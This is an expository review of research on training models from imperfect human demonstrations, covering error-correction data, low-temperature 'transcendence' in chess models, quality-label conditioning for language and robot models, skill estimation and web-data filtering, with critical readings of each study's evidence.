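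Recovery datasets usually avoid teaching the mistake itself. Ge and colleagues start each recovery recording after the failure has happened, so the policy never learns to imitate the actions that caused it. An error is harder to separate from its correction in text, because the two often share a sentence.

### Errors and corrections in mathematical reasoning

A language model that writes a wrong step has to continue from text that includes the error. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether pretraining on such errors, followed by corrections, helps. They used computer-generated school math problems that are solved one quantity at a time. Before each correct step, with a set probability, they inserted an attempt to compute a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a marker retracting the attempt.

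They tried error rates from 1% to 50% and kept the number of training tokens the same, so models trained on more errors saw fewer problems. Accuracy still generally rose with the error rate. The problems in one training set needed at most 15 operations. On test problems needing 23, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free training to 94% at a 50% error rate.

The model mostly did not learn to make the mistakes in its training data. At an error rate of 20%, it retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, and hiding the wrong steps from the training objective made little difference. This is because the inserted errors were random. Suppose a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half the examples contain an error there. Each correct option then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favors likely continuations still chooses correctly. Human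 errors are less evenly spread. If 40% of novices make the same mistake, a model trained on their work may reproduce it often, so this result may not carry over to human data.

Fine-tuning was a poor substitute for including the corrections in pretraining. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and trained them on corrections with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and it fell with the smallest versions. Updating all the parameters worked but took as much computation as pretraining on corrections. Detecting errors was much easier to learn. A small addition to the model pretrained on error-free solutions could detect errors with 99% accuracy, but using it to trigger new attempts raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to 80%. The experiment predates today's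 reasoning models, which often revise their work as they write, and is most useful as a controlled test of training data.

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (December 2025), Amjith, Dusad and colleagues tried a related idea in post-training. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, competition problems with the first step of a solution already written, and in some of them that step contained a deliberate error. They trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer, so it never had to imitate the error.

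| Model | Clean problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning without flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning with flawed steps | 41% | 24% |

Comparing either trained model with the original mixes the effect of the data with that of the new objective. The two trained models share an objective, so comparing them with each other is a fairer test of the flawed steps. But each was scored on only 100 problems, and the gap between 19% and 24% is five problems. The standard error of each score is about 4 percentage points, so the error ranges overlap and the gap could easily be chance. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, although their abstract calls the gain substantial. The result is weak evidence that training on flawed steps helps.

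### Do recoveries have to be collected on purpose?

Broad data contain more recoveries than expert data, but often not many. To get 50 demonstrations with a regrasp of the nut, a developer would need about 260 demonstrations from operators like robomimic's Worse group, or about 2,500 from operators like its Better group. Setting up failures deliberately is much quicker than waiting for less skilled operators to make mistakes. Operators in the EgoRecovery study recorded 49 robot recoveries an hour this way, compared with 62 ordinary successes, though the comparison with robomimic is rough because the tasks differ.

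Existing datasets also capture only part of the behavior that produced them. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most robot datasets remain strongly biased toward successful expert demonstrations, and that their creators often discard failures or label them only coarsely. Published text has a similar gap, and records of work in progress, such as student programming traces, can help fill it.

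Human records are also limited because they show people recovering from their own mistakes, and a model's mistakes may be different. A robot may misjudge an edge that no person would, or drift slowly in a way that an operator would correct without noticing. Demonstrations may include no example of either, no matter how many people contribute, and the surest way for developers to find such failures is to run the model.

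## Can a model trained on ordinary people outperform them?

A model trained to imitate ordinary chess players learns their mistakes, but it can still play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues show that whether this happens depends on how the model turns its learned probabilities into actions.

Their first result is a limit. Suppose again that k demonstrators contribute equally, so the model learns the average of their policies. Let R(f) be the average reward that policy f earns, such as the share of positions in which it plays the good move. Sampling from the average policy is like picking a demonstrator at random and letting that person act, so

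R(average policy) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ the largest R(f_i).

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a model that samples this way never beats its best demonstrator (Proposition 1). More data or a bigger model would not help, because the proof already assumes a perfect fit.

### Temperature as a vote

A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a model favors its likeliest actions. In the usual formula, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely action, and near zero the model chooses it almost every time. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, but it behaves the same way near zero, which is all their proofs need.)

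In the invented chess position, the mixed model gave the three moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.245 and 0.055. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to get 0.49, 0.060 and 0.003, then rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the first move's probability to 89%. The table shows how often each model plays the good move.

| Training data | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
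| Equal mix | 70% | 89% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| Novices only | 50% | 60% | 71% | 90% |

At a temperature of 0.25, the mixed model plays the good move more often than the human experts do. Even the model trained only on novices matches the experts at 0.1. But the expert-trained model also improves and stays ahead at every temperature, so the result is no reason to prefer ordinary players' games when there are enough expert ones.

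Zhang and colleagues compare low temperature to a majority vote. Suppose one player chooses the good move 45% of the time and a bad move 55% of the time, and another player does the same with a different bad move. On average, the good move gets 45% and each bad move 27.5%. A model at low temperature will therefore play the good move, although neither player favors it. (Counting each player's favorite would miss it, so the comparison with voting is a loose one.)

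According to Proposition 2, a model will outperform its best demonstrator at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most probable action.

Proposition 3 applies this to a single demonstrator who knows the best action but sometimes acts at random. The random choices spread thinly over all the actions, like the random errors in Ye and colleagues' math problems. The best action therefore stays the most probable, and a model at low temperature nearly always takes it.

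Proposition 4 covers specialists who each act perfectly in one kind of situation and guess at random in the rest. With five specialists and ten actions, the best action gets 28% of the choices and each of the others gets 8%, so a model that picks the most common action can be right in every specialty. To outperform every specialist, the model has to be tested on at least two specialties, since no model can beat a specialist on a test that covers only that person's specialty.

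### Chess models that beat their players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human data by training models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as text, one character at a time, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish at three strength settings, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

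At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Even the lower figure is a large gain, since a player rated 450 above an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the points in their games. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

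The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from. For every move in 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, they had Stockfish compare the low-temperature choice with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, each blunder has a low probability, and a low temperature removes most of them. (For a model meant to predict human moves, that would be a defect, and it also reduces variety.)

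They attribute the third model's failure to less diverse data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. To check whether the data were less diverse, they measured the entropy of the moves that people played in each position, adjusted for the number of legal moves, and found that average entropy fell as the rating limit rose.

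This is weak support. They could measure entropy only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. They compared only three datasets. All three models were also the same size, so the results may instead reflect a rating limit near 1500 for models of this size that aren't shown the board. Entropy also doesn't indicate whether the most popular move is good. If the novices in the invented example chose the good move 40% of the time and the common mistake 50% of the time, instead of the reverse, the entropy would be the same, but a low temperature would make the model worse.

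In a separate simulation with five artificial labelers, low temperature did help when the labelers' errors varied widely, but the researchers had made those errors independent of one another. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of any human expert.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu and colleagues call this kind of voting "denoising" and add two other ways for a model to outperform its demonstrators, selection and generalization. They tested all three using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated writers who knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about others, then trained language models on what those writers wrote.

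In the denoising experiment, each writer knew only 20% of the facts and had independent, random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such writers completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero, but was only about as accurate as a single writer at a temperature of 1. Each writer repeated the same false beliefs consistently, so the errors canceled out only because there were many writers.

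Selection works when people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each correctly answer 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If they write equal amounts about both fields, a model that samples from their average also scores 60%. If each instead writes 80% of the text about their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, even at a temperature of 1. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes equal contributions on every question.

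For two demonstrators, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that outperforming both in this way requires

average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0,

where r is a demonstrator's reward on a question, g is that person's share of the training data about it, and the average runs over the test questions. On the whole, the person who writes more about a question has to be the one who answers it better. In the experiments, writers who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a nearly perfect model if there were enough of them and they kept closely to what they knew.

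Generalization means answering a question that none of the writers could answer. One writer may know who founded a company and another may know where that person was born, but neither knows where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on single facts, plus 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same writer. The model then correctly answered 34% of questions that combined different writers' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Stating the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%, because at least one writer knew each step.

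A filter that keeps only the best all-round writers could hinder selection and generalization, because it might remove someone who is unreliable on most subjects but is the only good source on one.

### When most people make the same mistake

Low temperature makes a model worse if the most popular action is wrong. With the novices who choose the good move 40% of the time and the common mistake 50% of the time, the model plays the mistake half the time at a temperature of 1, 71% of the time at 0.25, and nearly always as the temperature approaches zero. Adding a few experts to the training data can fix this. In this example, the good move becomes the most probable once experts supply more than about 11% of the moves.

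Adding more novices would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates how much shared errors reduce the value of a large group. If the correlation between voters is γ, the vote share of n voters is only as stable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Correlation by itself only slows the vote's approach to the right answer. The lasting damage comes from shared causes that push each voter's accuracy below one half, since the majority then becomes more reliably wrong as the group grows.

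Majority votes among language models have the same weakness, although the voters in that case are trained models rather than the people in their training data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

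Voting works better when the voters' errors are less alike. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose between answers written by one strong model. This beat choosing the strong model's most frequent answer on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models.

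Self-consistency, which takes a model's most frequent answer over many samples, has an effect similar to lowering the temperature. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the final answer more likely to be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this happened on most of the hard science problems given to small models. Reasoning before answering may also make a model's errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

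### Learning popular falsehoods

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely under the model's training distribution, which means that training encourages it.

The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt telling it to avoid common myths, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94%. With a standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored only 20%, and it answered the question about the mirror by predicting seven years of bad luck. The smallest GPT-3 scored 37% with the same prompt.

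The smallest model scored higher partly because it more often gave uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment", which the researchers counted as true. When answers also had to be informative, the largest GPT-3 model did slightly better, at 18% against 14%. The researchers had also discarded some draft questions that the largest model consistently got right, which made the test harder for it. But it still scored lower than the smallest model on the 380 questions they had not filtered this way.

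Control questions give better evidence that the models were imitating popular falsehoods. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to remove the misconception, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies originated instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these edited questions. They did worse on the original questions, both at the temperature of zero used for the main results and at a temperature of 1, so the problem was already in the learned probabilities.

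The human score also suggests that a false answer can be common in text even when most people don't believe it. People may mention a superstition far more often than they deny it.

Later models do much better. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that larger base models no longer seem to do worse than smaller ones. It also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human accuracy on a new version with two answer options. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which the update attributes to post-training. Post-training changes the training objective as well as the data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of better examples.

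High scores on the two-option version may also partly reflect the style of the answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only six features, including length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The original multiple-choice version had a similar flaw, and *Gaming TruthfulQA* showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on it with the questions hidden. The 2025 update found that models performed similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests they did not rely much on the original flaw. Scores on either version are not directly comparable with the 58% from 2021, when the models had to write their own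 answers.

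## Can a model learn from everyone and still act like the best?

Lowering the temperature favors the most common action, so it helps only where most people are right. If a developer knows which demonstrations were good, a model can learn from all of them and still favor the good ones. One way is quality conditioning, where the developer labels each training example by how good the performance was, then requests the top label when using the model. Another is staged training, which uses broad data first and a small expert set last.

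### Learning with a quality label

Behavior cloning on pooled data learns p(a|s), the probability of action a in situation s. With quality conditioning, the model learns p(a|s, label) by the same procedure. Bayes' rule shows what happens when someone requests the top label:

p(a|s, top) = p(a|s) × p(top|s, a) / p(top|s).

Requesting the top label makes an action more likely if that action carries the label more often than the average action in the same situation. In the invented chess position, an equal mix of expert and novice games gave the good move a probability of 0.70. Experts made half of all moves but 64% of the good ones, so requesting expert play raises the probability to 0.70 × 0.64/0.50 ≈ 0.90, which is the experts' own rate.

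With enough expert games, a model trained only on them would reach the same 0.90. The novice games can help only because expert data are limited and the model shares what it learns across labels. For example, a robot can learn how cloth moves from a badly folded shirt as well as from a neat one. This sharing matters most in situations with few top-labeled examples, such as just after a mistake.

In an early test on language models, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used automatic tools to score each sentence or line of code in the training data, then put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The models had only 124 million parameters. On the task of avoiding offensive text, the output of a model with ordinary pretraining had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. The score was 0.0011 for a model trained with markers when the researchers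 requested "good" text.

The strongest alternative to the markers was a filter that dropped low-scoring documents. It reduced unwanted output nearly as well and was better at preventing violations of Python style rules. On two of the three tasks, though, the filtered model lost more general ability than a model trained by any other method, judged by how far its output differed from that of a much stronger model. But on a programming test with 100 tries per problem, the filtered model matched ordinary pretraining, while the model with markers fell short. The labels measured offensiveness, private information and code style rather than skill.

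### Training robots on labeled failures

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) applied quality conditioning to robots on a large scale. The model, released by the company Physical Intelligence in April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters and controls several types of robot from camera images and written instructions. Its training data include failed demonstrations, successful ones with many mistakes, and earlier models' runs during evaluations. The company had specialized some of those earlier models for single tasks by reinforcement learning.

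Three labels describe each performance:

| Label | What it records | What the researchers request at use |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the whole episode, in bins of 500 time steps | A length that only about 15% of the task's episodes beat |
| Quality | A human rating of the whole episode, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment, as marked by a person | No mistake |

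The labels go into the prompt along with the instruction. In the paper's example, a robot peeling vegetables gets the instruction to pick up the peeler and three labels: a speed of 8000 steps, a quality of 5 and no mistake. During training, the researchers removed all three labels from a random 15% of examples and also dropped each label separately 5% of the time, so each label was present in about 81% of examples.

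Because the model has also practiced without labels, it can compute what it would do with and without them, and the researchers can exaggerate the difference. This technique is called classifier-free guidance. For a choice among separate actions, it gives each action a probability proportional to

p(a|s, top) × [p(a|s, top) / p(a|s)]^β,

where a larger β means stronger guidance. Ai and colleagues used values from 1.3 to 2.2. In the chess position, a β of 1.3 would raise the good move from 90% to 98%. Lowering the temperature would have a similar effect there, but guidance favors actions that are typical of good performances rather than actions that are merely common.

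The finished model roughly matched the specialized models on making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, without any final training on those tasks. A version trained without the labels did worse on every task, especially in successes per hour, and so did a version trained without the evaluation runs. The second comparison is weak evidence about the value of failures, though, because that version also lacked the specialized models' runs.

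A more controlled experiment used only T-shirt and shorts folding. Ai and colleagues ranked the human demonstrations by speed and folding quality, then trained models on the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of them, each with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as the set grew, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Without labels, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the model worse.

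This is the best evidence here that labels change the value of weak demonstrations, because each pair of models was trained on the same data. But it covers one task, and the larger sets contain worse demonstrations as well as more of them. It therefore doesn't show how many flawed demonstrations are worth one good one when both are labeled. Guo and colleagues measured that ratio for unlabeled data.

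Another experiment tested the effect of variety in tasks rather than in skill. The researchers removed either the 20% of the data with the most diverse tasks or a random 20%. Removing the diverse data hurt performance much more on short tasks for which they had collected no data, such as wiping headphones. Filtering for polished demonstrations could do similar damage if it removed demonstrations of unusual tasks along with clumsy ones.

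### Estimating skill without labels

Rating every episode takes a lot of human work, and many datasets record only who gave each demonstration. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill while training the policy. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i follows the best policy, π*, some of the time and otherwise acts at random:

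π_i(a|s) = ρ_i π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/n,

where n is the number of possible actions and ρ_i, between 0 and 1, is the person's skill. (For continuous actions, lower skill instead means a wider spread around the best action.) Training adjusts π* and every ρ_i together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. People whose actions fit the shared pattern get high skill estimates, and their data then have more influence on π*. Skill can also depend on the situation, so that one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

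In a simulated task with ten demonstrators, only one of them competent, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavior cloning. The simulated errors were random, exactly as the method assumes. On robomimic's human recordings of the Square task, the gains were smaller:

| Operators | Behavior cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 66% | 73% |
| Okay | 45% | 53% |
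| Worse | 39% | 47% |
| Better and Worse | 73% | 77% |
| All six | 78% | 78% |

ILEED's gains were largest, at 7 or 8 percentage points, when all the operators had the same grade. It gained only 4 points on the mix of Better and Worse operators and nothing when all six operators were included. This makes it doubtful that the gains came mainly from telling good operators from bad ones. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

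ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of Lichess players by skill from their king-and-pawn endgames, without using their ratings. Its skill estimates for the top two groups were almost identical, at 0.9328 and 0.9329.

Skill estimates can be ambiguous even with unlimited data. Suppose everyone chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. The best policy may have these same probabilities, and everyone may follow it perfectly. Or the best policy may always choose the first action, and everyone may follow it 70% of the time and choose at random otherwise, which produces the same 80%, 10% and 10%. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can rule out such alternatives if it is given the skills each situation requires and those skills overlap enough between situations.

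Their assumption that errors are random is a more serious limitation for human data. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, the method may treat the mistake as the best action and rate the few experts as unskilled.

### Broad data first, expert data last

A model trained in stages doesn't need a label when it is used. The last stage makes it act more like the experts in the situations they cover, and the developer hopes it will retain what it learned earlier for other situations. Hanna's chess model was trained this way, first on public games and then on elite ones.

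π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, used it for robots. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, argue that high-quality data alone contain too few recoveries, while varied, lower-quality data alone don't teach a model to act efficiently. They trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and then on curated demonstrations of particular tasks, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest. The curated demonstrations followed a consistent, fluent strategy.

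On a set of long tasks such as folding laundry and packing eggs, the full recipe did better overall than each stage alone, with the biggest advantages on the hardest tasks. That supports training in stages, but not specifically the argument about recovery, because the first stage added far more data, from more tasks and more robots, and the scores don't separate recovery from ordinary competence. Each score is also an average of only ten trials.

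The best-known evidence from language models comes from very small fine-tuning sets. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. In 2025, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues) applied the idea to mathematical reasoning, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, rose from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples in the original collection gave 53%, a difference of one problem.

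*LIMO*, the other 2025 paper, reached 57% on the same competition with 817 examples and the same starting model. It also tested what the starting model contributes by fine-tuning an older Qwen model of the same size on those examples. That model scored only about 10%. Since the examples were the same, most of the difference must come from what the two models had learned before.

These results show that a small set of expert examples can be enough for the last step of training, but not that expert data are enough alone. LLaMA had already trained on more than a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and the Qwen models had been through extensive pretraining and some post-training. A new model trained on only 1,000 excellent answers would not learn to write English. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning also measures the effect of post-training, though in these cases the added step was still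 imitation. The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to interpret because GPT-4 had different pretraining and had also gone through reinforcement learning.

Korbak and colleagues tested whether labels work as well when introduced late in training. They kept the total amount of training the same but used ordinary pretraining for the first half, or the first nine-tenths, before introducing scores. On the task of avoiding personal information, the rate of unwanted output was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with the best late method in the second half, and 0.0023 in the last tenth. Starting early also meant scoring more data, so the advantage may come from the amount of feedback as much as from its timing.

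Developers can combine the two approaches. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained a robot model with labels for good and bad actions, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task with every action labeled good. This worked better than pretraining without labels followed by the same kind of fine-tuning. They then had the robot practice and added its attempts and an operator's corrections to the labeled data.

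A model that takes skill labels as input can still act at a lower level on request. Staged training produces a single policy, so a developer who later wants to know what a novice would do may have to go back to the model from the first stage.

### Wrong labels and lucky successes

Quality conditioning depends on accurate labels. If 20% of the labels in the chess example were wrong at random, requesting expert play would produce the good move 82% of the time instead of 90%. If half were wrong, the rate would fall to 70%, the same as with no labels. Systematic errors can do more damage, for example if the raters prefer a flashy style that often fails.

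Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, measured how much wrong labels hurt performance on a simulated task of putting a lid on a box. Their labels describe progress, whether an action is good and how to correct it. The labels affect training through an extra term in the objective rather than a prompt.

| Labels | Success with behavior cloning |
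|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| Accurate, from a program written for the task | 80.4% |
| The same labels, shuffled among the examples | 55.6% |
| Written by OpenAI's o4-mini | 55.2% |

The o4-mini labels helped no more than shuffled ones. They agreed with the program on whether an action was good only 46% of the time, and on how to correct the movement 19% of the time. Results varied a lot between training runs. The o4-mini labels worked better for a diffusion policy when the researchers used a larger language model to learn from them. Newer models may label more accurately, but a fluent description of a robot's movement is clearly not enough on its own.

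Even accurate labels can also lead a model to imitate lucky attempts. Suppose 90% of demonstrators try a risky grasp that works half the time, and 10% use a safe grasp that always works. Of every 100 attempts, 45 succeed with the risky grasp and 10 with the safe one. A model trained on these attempts and asked to succeed will choose the risky grasp 82% of the time, because 45 of the 55 successes used it. More data of the same kind would not change this.

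Amin and colleagues reduce the problem by scoring each action against the expected outcome. A second model estimates how many steps the robot still needs. If the estimate is 500 steps and, 50 steps later, it is 400, the actions in between saved 50 steps. The researchers call the number of steps saved the "advantage" and label an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task. A robot that starts with a badly crumpled shirt can therefore get positive labels even if it finishes late. Luck still affects the labels, since a risky grasp that happens to work also saves steps.

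They mark an operator's corrections as positive without scoring them, which assumes the operator always corrects well. They acknowledge that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts don't do it with consistent quality.

### Requests the data can't support

A developer can request a level that no demonstrator reached, such as a chess rating of 3000 from a model trained on games by players rated up to 2000. The model will still act, but the training data don't determine how. When Ai and colleagues request a speed, they avoid this problem by choosing one that demonstrators or earlier models had already achieved on the same task. Strong guidance can cause a similar problem even when the label appeared in the training data. Amin and colleagues warn that it can push a robot toward extreme actions and make its behavior aggressive.

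Some requests pair familiar labels with a situation where those labels are rare in the training data. If a robot drops a cup, the whole episode may be rated 3 for quality, even if the recovery is excellent, so the data has few close matches for a request for quality 5 just after a drop. π0.7's separate mistake label should help, because a segment that shows a clean recovery can count as free of mistakes, but the paper doesn't test this case separately.

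Without an explicit label, a model may infer a quality level from its prompt. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early programming model, found that the model wrote worse code when the prompt contained examples with subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size. We would expect this from a good imitator, since files that begin with bugs tend to have more bugs later.

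Later work also found large effects. In 2023, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues reported that a single potential bug in unfinished code could cut a model's success rate by more than half. That result is harder to interpret, because the model had to both work around the bug and write the rest of the code. In the Codex test, the bugs were in separate examples, so it is more likely that the model was inferring what quality of code to write.

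Explicitly asking for quality weakens a bad prompt's influence but doesn't remove it. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would make their models misbehave. On the task of avoiding personal information, the model pretrained with markers took ten rounds of search to misbehave as much as a model given markers only in fine-tuning did after one. But the first model's unwanted output was still rising when the search ended.

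## Does filtering web text for quality produce better language models?

A small fine-tuning set like LIMA's builds on pretraining, and developers seldom use pretraining text unfiltered. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known open training set, keeps only about 2% of the archived text it started from. Whether filtering helps depends on what the filter removes and how much training the developer can do.

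### How a quality filter scores a page

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyzed the widely used kind of filter that relies on a classifier. It works in five steps:

1. The developer picks a small reference set of text that seems good.
2. A small model turns each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in this study), so that similar documents get similar lists.
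3. The developer trains a classifier to tell reference documents from an equal number of ordinary web documents.
4. The classifier gives every web document a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the document is to come from the reference set.
5. The developer keeps the top-scoring fraction.

"Quality" here means resemblance to the reference set, not the author's expertise. DCLM-Baseline's reference set combined answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with synthetic data made for training AI assistants. An amateur's clear explanation could easily outscore a specialist's terse notes.

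Even resemblance is not quite the right word. If p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of document x in the reference set and on the web, a perfect classifier gives the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

which rewards documents for being rare on the web as well as common in the reference set. Suppose science explainers make up 10% of the reference set and 1% of the web, while personal advice makes up 20% and 10%. Explainers score 0.91 and advice only 0.67, although the reference set contains twice as much advice. A strict filter would keep the explainers and drop the advice.

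This accounts for a puzzling result from Nait Saada and colleagues, who trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered against several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. But for most reference sets, the models' predictions of the reference text improved at first and then got worse as filtering became stricter. For two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text less well than a model trained without the filter. When the researchers divided one reference set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering kept improving prediction of the top group and sharply worsened prediction of the bottom one.

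They also filtered the web once to build a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%. They then used the set as the reference for a second round of filtering, and a model trained on the top 1% from that round scored 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and that it brings the training data closer to common tests. Higher test scores are therefore not good evidence that a model has become better at predicting good writing in general.

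In all these experiments, the filtered set was large enough that no model had to train on the same text twice. The experiments therefore don't measure the main drawback of a strict filter, which is that it can leave too little text to train on without repetition.

### Large models can do best with no filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested that downside directly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

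| Version | What it keeps | Share left | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Documents containing common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
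| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version for longer and longer, repeating the text as needed, and looked for the best result from each version. They scored the models by average negative log-likelihood on three collections of cleaned or educational text, a choice that should, if anything, favor the filters.

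Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version except DCLM-Baseline, and they seemed unlikely ever to catch up. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five filtered versions. The best score, 3.37 nats, came from a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. Results on question-answering tests were noisier but broadly similar.

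Fourteen million tokens is very little text, so the researchers also tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had. It still did worse than the unfiltered text. But only DCLM-Baseline was filtered with a quality classifier of the kind described above, so the experiment is better evidence about filtering in general than about the best way to choose a reference set.

The researchers then deliberately added two kinds of junk. One was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and the other was additional web documents with their words in random order. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled documents overtook the one trained without them after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model with eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which was still improving when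 training stopped. Random strings mostly did little harm to large models.

The shuffled documents helped because they were new. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". A large model can also learn to recognize scrambled text from its first few words and predict it separately, whereas a small model must use the same limited capacity for both kinds of text. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where no earlier text shows which kind it is.

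False statements are a different matter, because they look like ordinary text. Suppose a share p of the relevant documents gives the right answer, and a filter keeps a fraction t of those documents and a fraction w of the wrong ones. In a simple model that Mohri and colleagues analyze, filtering lowers the loss on that answer by

−ln[p + (1 − p) w/t].

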